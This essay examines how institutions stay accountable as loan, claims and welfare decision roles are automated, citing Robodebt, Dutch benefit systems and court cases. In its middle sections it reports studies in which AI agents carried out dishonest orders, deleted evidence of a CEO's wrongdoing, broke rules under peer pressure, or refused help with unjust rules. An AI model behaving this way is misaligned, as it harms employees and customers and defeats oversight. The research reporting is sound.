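# Keeping an institution accountable as its decision roles are automated one at a time

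## What accountability requires and which roles make up a decision

Banks, insurers, benefit agencies, online platforms and armed forces make decisions about people in bulk, and they increasingly use software for part of the work. They usually automate one task, work with the result for a year or two, and then automate the next. Accountability requires someone to explain a decision to a body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. After enough tasks have been automated, this may have stopped working, although nobody can identify which step broke it.

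In an invented case, a baker asked her bank for €40,000 to replace an oven, and the bank refused. A clerk gathered her accounts, tax returns and credit report, and an analyst turned them into a risk score. A loan officer read the file and recommended refusal, the branch manager approved the recommendation, and the loan officer wrote to the baker to explain the refusal. When she complained, someone at head office who had never seen the file heard her appeal. Each of these jobs is a decision role, and their sequence, from intake to final appeal, is the decision chain. The refusal is an adverse decision, one that goes against the person it concerns.

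Now the bank automates these roles one at a time. A feed from the baker's current account replaces the clerk, who knew that roadworks outside the shop explained two bad months. An outside firm supplies a model that produces the score, and the analyst moves to other work. The supplier of such a system is called its provider, and the bank, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer. A cut-off score then determines the recommendation. The manager becomes a human reviewer, who must confirm, change or reject what an automated system proposes, and now handles two hundred proposals a day instead of fifteen. A template fills in the letter from a list of standard reasons. Finally, the bank uses the same model for appeals, so the model re-runs the baker's file with the same data and she gets the same answer. Each step had a sensible business case, and some probably made the bank's lending more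 consistent. The bank can still name the manager who approved the refusal, but it is much less clear that anyone there can explain why the baker was refused.

### A relation between an actor and a forum

The definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, broke the idea into seven elements to test whether an official or agency was subject to accountability at all. Accountability requires that (1) an actor has a relationship with a forum in which (2) the actor is obliged, formally or informally, (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; (5) the forum can ask questions and (6) pass judgment; and (7) the actor may face consequences.

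A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional body or a journalist. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the elements apply fairly easily to a private lender. The baker's bank answers to its own appeals staff, the courts and a banking supervisor. The consequences need only be possible, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen have no enforcement powers, but they often secure redress because a parliament or a minister acts on their findings.

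The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that institutions often offer in place of accountability. Transparency helps a forum do its work, but a bank can publish forty pages about its scoring model without answering to anyone. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and technical limits, which steer conduct in advance but don't oblige anyone to justify what they did.

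Accountability also differs from moral responsibility and legal liability, though people use the three terms interchangeably. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, and philosophers usually require that the person knew the relevant facts and had control over the act. Legal liability concerns whom a court can order to pay, put things right or suffer a penalty, and some legal rules impose it without fault. One can apply without another. The bank may owe compensation for an error that no employee deserves blame for. The manager may deserve blame for waving files through, even if no forum asks about it. The bank may also give a full account to a court and be found not liable.

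### What software can take over, and how far

Calling a decision "automated" conveys very little, because its parts can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. A bank might automate the first two completely, have software recommend a decision but let an officer make it, and leave the fourth to a person.

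Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When the baker's bank bought the scoring model, it didn't change the loan officer's job description, but the officer went from judging a bakery to judging the model's score. This created a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

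The four functions don't include two of the six roles in the baker's case, explaining a refusal and hearing an appeal, which both come after the action. The bank answers to the baker through these two roles, so an institution that plans its automation by the four functions alone can easily forget to plan for them.

Accountability also depends on when a person can intervene. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that institutions normally assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, and that an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, can run several of those points together. By the time a person sees the result, it may be too late to intervene. The essay also argues that the capacity to make decisions grows much faster than the capacity to answer for them, because one more automated decision takes almost no extra work, while each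 disputed decision still needs someone's attention. As a rough check, it suggests asking which mechanisms for review, correction and appeal would grow with the system if its use increased a hundredfold. The essay has no measurements to support this argument, but the argument fits the baker's manager, who has two hundred files a day.

### Where the discretion goes

The best early account of automation by stages is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which covers Dutch student grants. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has discretion over what they get. Dutch grant officers once had a lot of discretion. They knew many of their students, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts.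 They also gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for university.

In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers, at first only to store information and print the officers' decisions. This step was harmless in itself, but it forced the department to standardise the steps before it. Printed letters needed templates, which needed fixed categories of outcome. Those categories called for a standard assessment, which determined which facts were worth collecting. By the early 1980s the officers still had formal responsibility for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 made the change official. Staff now typed in forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application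 only if the student lodged a formal objection. In the 1990s students began to enter the data themselves, and the typing jobs started to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end state a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion remains there with the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code. They settle the meaning of a vague term for everyone at once. When the designers of the grant system programmed the rules on travel expenses, they chose a reading of the law that an administrative court later rejected.

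Automation brought improvements. It ended the sewing discount and the penalty for owning a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose markedly once expert systems fully supported them. The drawback is in how unusual cases are handled. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the prosecutor to reduce the fine. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced the old procedure.

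*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update, shows how far automation went. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. Agencies also rely on each other's decisions. A tax decision fixes a citizen's official income, which goes into a national database, and other agencies take that figure as given when they run means-tested schemes.

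The same chapter qualifies the claim that discretion simply moved up from front-line staff. Zouridis and colleagues report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which these staff kept some freedom of interpretation but exercised it out of sight. Staff who enter the data can adjust it to get the result they think is right. This may be worse for accountability than open discretion, because a forum cannot question a judgment it does not know was made.

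Bovens and Zouridis limit their claims to agencies like these, which apply detailed if/then rules to very large numbers of similar cases. The designers could read the rules they had written, but a lender whose model learned its patterns from past loans may not be able to read what the model applies.

### Many hands, and machines that learn

An old difficulty gets worse as the chain lengthens. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands in 1980: so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it. People join committees, follow habits they did not choose, add rules of their own and leave before the results come in. Bovens speaks of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and sets out four ways in which a forum can respond:

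- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it from identifying anyone.
- It can go to the person at the top, who takes the blame outside and deals with subordinates inside.
- It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust.
- It can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens regards this as morally the most adequate, but it requires knowing who did what.

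The contributors in the baker's case now include the provider, the credit bureau and whoever chose the cut-off score. The fourth approach has become harder with every purchase.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough knowledge or control to bear responsibility fairly for a harm. Moral responsibility requires both. Ordinarily, the manufacturer passes control to the operator with a manual that explains how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This division breaks down when a machine keeps changing its own rules after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, badly damaging a business deal. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, and the building's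 operator did nothing wrong.

The lift example only partly fits a loan. The lift learns while it runs, whereas a bank can freeze its scoring model and test it before use, so it can know a good deal about how often the model errs. Matthias's example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist is closer to the bank's situation. He considers having an expert check every diagnosis, but rejects the idea because nobody would need the software if an expert were available. Lenders have a milder version of this problem. A reviewer who reworked every file from scratch would cancel most of the savings that justified the software, so the bank always has a reason to want less review than it advertises.

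Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has conflated several problems. They distinguish four gaps and trace them to organisations, law and outsourcing as well as to learning machines.

| Gap | What goes missing | How it might look for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because all those involved have a fair excuse | The refusal was a mistake that neither bank nor provider could have foreseen |
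| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to one another | The loan officer cannot tell her why the bank said no |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a forum | If the lender were a state agency, the people able to explain might work for a private contractor |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm beforehand | The model's developers look at default rates and nothing else |

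Matthias's argument mainly concerns the gap in the first row. The gaps in the middle two rows matter more to someone who has to keep an institution accountable, and even quite simple software can create them. The Dutch grant system, for example, did not learn from data.

### Can the institution answer instead?

Several philosophers think that the gap is smaller than it looks. One reply is that the search for a guilty individual overlooks the organisation. Building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that firms, courts and states are themselves agents. Social scientists cannot explain what a firm does without ascribing goals and beliefs to it, which is a provisional reason to think that it really has them. A bank passes this test, but a crowd of pedestrians does not. A group must do more than act on goals to be a moral agent.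 List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that groups that do qualify can bear a responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members, and so can fill some of the gap when no individual is to blame.

List goes further and suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, finds the demand for moral machines too onerous, and adds that a liability transfer fills a gap only by relying on norms of group responsibility that themselves need justification. That seems right in the baker's case. If the bank must answer for the refusal, the reason is that banks are responsible for their lending, whether or not the model is an agent.

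Daniel Tigard's more radical objection, as Danaher (2022) summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, is that there is no responsibility gap. Either someone can trace responsibility to a human, or no fitting target for blame exists and the demand for one was misplaced. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, challenge the premises behind the gap. Evidence from cognitive science suggests that people also have limited knowledge of, and control over, their own conduct, so these limits cannot be what sets AI apart.

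Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a comparison with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers already have settled standards of care for bridges, and that the point in dispute is whether anyone can set such standards for AI.

Together, these replies weaken the claim that learning machines leave harms for which nothing and nobody can answer, but they help the baker less. Tigard's dilemma is about blame, and the baker may not want to blame anyone. She wants to know why the bank refused her and to have the roadworks taken into account. List's reply gives her an institution to complain to, but an institution can accept responsibility for a decision it cannot explain.

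### Three failures that need not coincide

Checking whether an institution is still accountable therefore means checking legal responsibility, the audit trail and human judgment. Legal responsibility fails when the law identifies no person or organisation that must answer for an adverse decision. The audit trail, the records from which an outsider can reconstruct how the institution made a decision, fails when those records are missing or do not go back far enough. Human judgment fails when nobody who reviewed the case had the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

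The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s show the third failure without the first. They were responsible on paper for decisions they no longer made. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) sees the same danger for people who supervise drone swarms in disaster response. They may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or dissent, and whoever was closest to the system then tends to be blamed. But people could still challenge the Dutch grant system after front-line judgment was lost, because a court could examine the programmed rule on travel expenses and did reject it.

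The baker's bank could fail in the opposite way. Suppose the bank is liable for its lending, and its manager spends an hour on the baker's file and decides independently. If the provider replaced the scoring model in March and kept no copy, nobody can show in June how the model produced the February score. In Matthias's lift example, a complete log of every journey might show exactly why the lift never came, but the stranded executive would still have no one to sue under German law as Matthias understands it.

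## Mapping the roles and what each one contributes before automating any

The baker's bank replaced its clerk with a data feed without first writing down what the clerk did. By the time anyone asked why roadworks no longer affected its decisions, the one person who had known about them had left. An institution can avoid this by mapping its decision chain while the people in each role are still there to describe what they do.

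An ordinary business case won't produce such a map. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model how a cost-minimising organisation would divide work between employees and AI agents. The model adds a charge for risk to each candidate's cost, and in its simplest version the cheapest candidate gets the whole task. It takes each task as given and, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't fully cover how staff refer exceptional problems upward or how the organisation allocates accountability. A role map exists largely to record those two things.

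### Five questions for each role

The best place to start is with real files. Whoever draws the map should pick a few recent adverse decisions, including one or two that someone handled unusually, and follow each from intake to final appeal, noting everyone who touched it. Job titles are a poor guide, because one person may hold two roles and two departments may share one. The next step is to put five questions to the people who do the work:

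- What do you decide? Not forwarding a case counts as a decision.
- What discretion do you have? Giving two experienced colleagues the same file often reveals more than asking them.
- What do you know that no file records? It helps to ask what they would tell a replacement that isn't in the manual.
- Whom do you answer to, inside the institution and outside it?
- What could you refuse to do? The follow-up is when someone last refused, and what happened to them.

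An invented home insurer might end up with this map for water-damage claims:

| Role | Decides | Discretion | Knows, but no file records | Answers to | Could refuse to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Whether a report becomes a claim | Accepting late or incomplete forms | Which callers are confused, not evasive | Contact-centre manager | Close a claim over a missing form |
| Fraud screener | Which claims go to investigators | Clearing a flagged claim | Which honest builders write odd invoices | Head of fraud | Flag customers by postcode |
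| Loss adjuster | Cause and cost of the damage | How far to believe the customer | Which streets flood from a blocked culvert | Head of claims, professional body | Change the stated cause |
| Coverage assessor | Whether to recommend payment | Reading terms such as "gradual damage" | How the firm settled past disputes over a term | Technical manager | Use a reading that a court has rejected |
| Claims manager | Payment or denial | Paying outside the strict terms | Which assessors are too harsh | Claims director, regulator | Approve denials in bulk |
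| Customer correspondent | Which reasons the customer gets | Sending a weak denial back | Which phrases customers misread | Head of customer service | Give reasons that aren't the real ones |
| Appeals handler | Whether a denial stands | Hearing new evidence | Which complaints keep recurring, and from which team | Complaints director, ombudsman | Uphold a denial unread |

The map should include discretion that nobody would want to defend. If the claims manager pays more readily when a friendly broker calls, that belongs in the third column too.

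Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, suggests also asking, for each automated function, who could explain a decision, and on what basis, if a regulator challenged it three years from now. Shabad wants a senior leader to be able to do this without notes and under hostile questioning, which probably rewards confident talkers. Asking for a name is still useful, because some rows won't have one. Shabad's main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer some of their regulator's questions during its financial-crime scandal. The regulator blamed poorly documented decisions, so the case supports keeping better records at least as much as expecting leaders to remember more.

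### What the job description leaves out

Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme is a good case for studying what staff contribute beyond their listed duties. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) explains that the scheme compared fortnightly welfare payments with annual tax records by spreading the year's income evenly across the fortnights. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to owe money.

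Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in the files and wrote to her supervisor and a help desk in 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and she retired in mid-2017. She later told a royal commission what she had seen. She had noticed that something was wrong, objected, reported it and testified, but an efficiency review of her post would probably have counted only the files she closed.

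Software has a mixed record on unusual cases. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 configurations of language models with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of these cases, yet most still refused to help, and the share of requests they helped with ranged from 7.7% to 58%. The result may not carry over to a claims system, because the test involved users asking for advice, but it suggests that a model can recognise an exception and still apply the rule.

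Refusing a bad order is the contribution with the most evidence. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people write instructions for a human or AI agent that would report die rolls for money or declare income for tax. When the instructions called for outright cheating, AI agents carried out about 60% to 95% of them, while human agents carried out about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

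Those models, including GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models as agents in a fictional company. The chief executive had apparently harmed an employee who had uncovered fraud, and told the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models complied in at least half of their ten runs. Four never did, and one of these, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. The test used only one scenario and one prompt, but the spread means that an insurer can't tell whether a model will refuse such an order just from knowing that the model is recent.

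Testing a model once before purchase isn't enough. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that pressure from simulated colleagues could make a compliant agent break a rule or a non-compliant one comply. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its written reasoning before breaking it.

Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the orders. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full honesty. An insurance director who would never tell a loss adjuster to misstate the cause of a leak might be comfortable setting a lower payout target for a model.

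Reporting wrongdoing takes more than refusing to join in. *Avalon-M1* (2026) put AI agents in the role of engineers who had to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage of training, but their reporting rate fell and later recovered. Automation can also take away the remaining staff's ability to disobey. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) discusses the concern that a digitalised workplace may leave nobody, human or machine, able to do so. If the insurer's new system has no button for "pay despite the rule", the claims manager has lost that power, even if the organisation chart still shows it.

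Testimony about a decision can matter years later. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and obtained more than 958,000 documents. It needed both because, as Mulgan notes, officials had not recorded many key meetings and decisions. In 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC (2026) names both). Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A complete log could well be more reliable than an adjuster's memory, but it won't contain what the head of claims told the adjuster in the corridor.

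The last omission is training. Shabad argues that the junior analytical jobs firms automate first are also where people learn the judgment they need in senior ones. The essay offers no data for this, but the insurer can check how many of its appeals handlers started as claims handlers. If most did, automating the claims role in the table's first row will leave the insurer with nobody to fill the appeals role in the last row in ten years or so, even if the reviewers who stay keep their skills.

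Keeping staff is not sufficient. Robodebt had people in nearly every role, but Mulgan describes leaders who discouraged bad news, heads of legal teams who didn't pass on their own lawyers' doubts, and officials who chose to stay silent. One of the two people in the corruption finding, a deputy secretary, had emailed her concerns about the averaging while the scheme was still a proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and give them better channels for feedback afterwards. An entry under "could refuse to" in the insurer's map is of little use unless the refusal would reach someone able to act on it.

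### How a role becomes decisive under its old name

A role can gain power without a change of title. Suppose the insurer's fraud screener used to pass suspicious claims to an investigator, but the software that replaces the screener closes the riskiest ones by letter. The role still appears as screening on the organisation chart, though it now includes denying claims.

Recruitment software works in a similar way. Thousands of companies screen applicants with tools from the software firm Workday, which can reject candidates automatically or advance them, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. A recruiter at the employer need never see an applicant whom the software rejects. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the lawsuit, alleges discrimination and says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the tools and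 was rejected every time. The law firm Duane Morris notes that a June 2026 ruling did not decide the merits, so the case doesn't yet show whether the screening was unfair.

A recommendation becomes decisive when the next person nearly always follows it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to propose immigration decisions and enforcement action, and officials accept or reject each proposal. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must write an explanation when they reject a proposal but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department sets no targets for acceptance and encourages staff to reject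 unsuitable proposals. Both accounts can be true, since an official with a backlog may be free to disagree and still find that agreeing is always quicker. The EU's highest court applied similar reasoning to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

For each role on the map, the insurer should record the share of cases that end there without anyone later seeing them and the share of the role's outputs that the next role changes. It should measure both before it automates anything and again after every step. If the claims manager goes from changing one recommendation in twelve to one in five hundred, either the recommendations have become much better or the coverage assessor's software now decides claims. The insurer can't tell which from these figures alone, but it can use them to decide where to investigate.

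### Why the steps have to be judged together

Suppose three people at the insurer can each catch a wrongful denial, and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of wrongful denials get past all three and reach the customer.

The insurer now replaces one checker a year with software. Each new system also misses 20% of errors, so the insurer can truthfully report in each business case that quality is unchanged. But if all three systems have the same blind spot, the second and third miss exactly what the first missed, and up to 200 out of 1,000 errors get through. Evaluating each step separately would not have revealed this.

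Real checks usually fall between these extremes, and they can miss many of the same errors without being identical. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 errors are easy to catch, and each check misses 5% of them. The other 200 involve handwritten invoices, and each check misses 80% of those. Each check still misses 200 errors in total, or 20%. But about 102 of the handwritten cases and almost none of the easy ones get past all three checks, so roughly 10% of errors reach customers, nearly thirteen times the figure for independent checks.

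Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for two roles, in an article about software security. Let *b* be the chance that the first role makes an error on a particular case, and *t* the chance that the second fails to catch it. Averaged over all cases, the probability that an error escapes is

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first part is the value we would get if the two roles' errors were independent. The covariance is positive when the cases the first role gets wrong tend to be hard for the second to check.

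Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the insurer's checking software misses 10% of planted mistakes but 30% of the assessment model's real mistakes, the ratio is 3. The hard part is finding the real mistakes, because someone has to rework a sample of claims from scratch.

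The old arrangement wasn't as good as 0.8% either. Ghanem recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A claims manager who reads the assessor's recommendation before opening the file also loses some independence. So the insurer should measure how its human checkers fail together before it blames or credits the software.

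### When AI systems check other AI systems

Buying a second model to check the first is the obvious way to restore an independent check, and recent results suggest that it does so only in part. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models acting as judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the size of the panel and *ρ* the average correlation:

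effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

For the ten judges, this comes to about 3.5. The figure describes how much statistical evidence their votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean three or four judges could replace the panel.

Stronger models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety benchmark, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

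In this study, the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one, so changing supplier made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found a higher correlation among models from the same developer, so a second vendor may help somewhat. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Even a different type of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

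Diversity still has value. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI agents write 48 versions of the program that Knight and Leveson had used, then tested each version on a million inputs. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. Voting helped, but if the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the groups would have had fewer than one failure. Hossain and colleagues added weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies.

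*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing models' answers won't reveal an error they consistently share, because the answers won't contradict each other. The insurer therefore also needs some checks that don't depend on disagreement between models. A simple calculation can confirm that a payment equals the loss minus the excess, without relying on any model's output. A person can inspect the house, ideally before seeing the model's verdict.

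Ghanem points out that automated checks can only test work against a specification, and somebody has to decide whether the specification is right. Three flawless systems could have confirmed that every Robodebt calculation averaged the income correctly, but Taylor objected to averaging it at all.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a much larger version of this concern. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't mistreat them too badly, and clerks and soldiers can use their discretion or refuse an order. The paper compares this with states that live on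 oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

According to this argument, AI weakens the second kind of influence as it takes over the work. Competition pushes firms and governments to automate because those that hold back fall behind. Elections may continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems what the law is and how to write it. Pressure in one area spreads to others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence policy. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in a permanent loss of human control. They support the argument with historical comparisons rather than measurements, and the later steps are much more speculative than the first.

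*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of this argument but rejects its conclusion. It mainly objects that the convincing versions either require AI that doesn't do what people want or leave a few people in power rather than no one. Humans would still own capital when wages disappeared, governments could tax what AI earned, and leaders with truthful AI advisers would foresee losing control. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

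That is a good reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to a policyholder. If the insurer's directors still control the claims software and it does exactly what they want, the software is well aligned by the usual standard. But there is no longer anyone between the directors and the customer who might refuse to carry out a bad instruction.

The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises scenarios of this kind for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out resistance and conflict, which have often redirected technologies. Robodebt partly supports both points. It provoked objections, a royal commission and eventually findings against individuals. But it ran in various forms from 2016 to 2019 despite early warnings, and the inquiry relied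 on people who had been inside the scheme. Slow change helps only if someone is still in a position to notice it and willing to speak up.

A more awkward objection is that dependence on people has often served the public badly. The Dutch grant officers' sewing discount, for example, ended only when computers were introduced. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that automating government might reduce low-level corruption. This is plausible, since a builder can't bribe a claims model, although the Dutch case is evidence about arbitrary decisions rather than bribery.

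The gain, however, is in reducing misconduct by junior staff. Software may do much less to prevent dishonest instructions from the top, and experiments by Köbis and colleagues and by Rivasseau suggest that it can remove an obstacle to carrying them out. In Robodebt, the compliance officer objected, and a deputy secretary was among those found to have acted corruptly.

The insurer should therefore record on its map whom each piece of discretion protects. Software that ends the claims manager's favours for a friendly broker is an improvement. The loss adjuster's refusal to change the stated cause of a leak, however, protects the customer against the insurer. Before automating that role, the insurer has to give someone else the power to refuse.

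## Establishing who is legally responsible after each role is automated

Replacing the insurer's loss adjuster with software removes a person whom a court could question and a professional body could discipline. The insurer's legal responsibility changes much less, because it still has a contract with the customer. If the policy covers the leak, the insurer owes the money whether a person or a program misread the photographs.

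In many other kinds of claim, the institution's own liability also usually remains after a role is automated, but it becomes harder to find an individual at fault and to prove what went wrong. How far this holds depends on the kind of claim, and in a few cases the institution's liability weakens too.

### When an employer answers for its staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The claimant has to show that the employee committed the wrong. A program is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong that its owner would be liable for. Once software has replaced the employee, the claimant usually has to show that the institution broke a duty of its own.

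In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to said they could not, and the airline refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

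The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had committed negligent misrepresentation, rather than treating the chatbot as a careless employee. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt needed only a screenshot. Moffatt had also phoned the airline, but there was no evidence of whether the employee had mentioned the rule on late applications, so in this case the chatbot left a better record than the phone call.

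The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a statement that anyone could compare with the airline's published policy. Customers whose claims are flagged by a fraud model don't have that kind of evidence, because they can't see the score.

Some researchers would go further than Air Canada and let courts proceed against the software. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare this with maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's funds. Their proposal is meant for agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that pays for its own servers and keeps running after its maker dies. An insurer can be located and has assets, so making its software separately liable would mostly give the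 customer a defendant with less money.

### Duties that an institution cannot hand over

Some duties are non-delegable, which means an institution can give the work to someone else but remains legally responsible for how they do it. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a pupil suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractors had been negligent, even if the authority had chosen them carefully.

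The court's test for this doctrine requires negligence by whoever performed the task, which is a weakness in a doctrine that otherwise looks well suited to automation. If an English institution gives the task to software and nobody who built or ran it was careless, there may be no negligence for the institution to answer for.

Automation does less to weaken legal duties that don't depend on carelessness. An insurer must pay what the policy promises, and a US lender must give its reasons for refusing credit, however complex its model is. The same is true of discrimination law where it covers disparate impact, which means a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

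### Workday and the provider as agent

Discrimination law may also apply to the provider. Derek Mobley sued Workday over its hiring software without suing any of the employers that had rejected him. His case relies on wording in US law that covers "any agent" of an employer. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, the theory is that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so the company, rather than its algorithm, is their agent.

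In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed on this theory but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. On the facts alleged, Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet would only be a tool, and its maker would not be liable.

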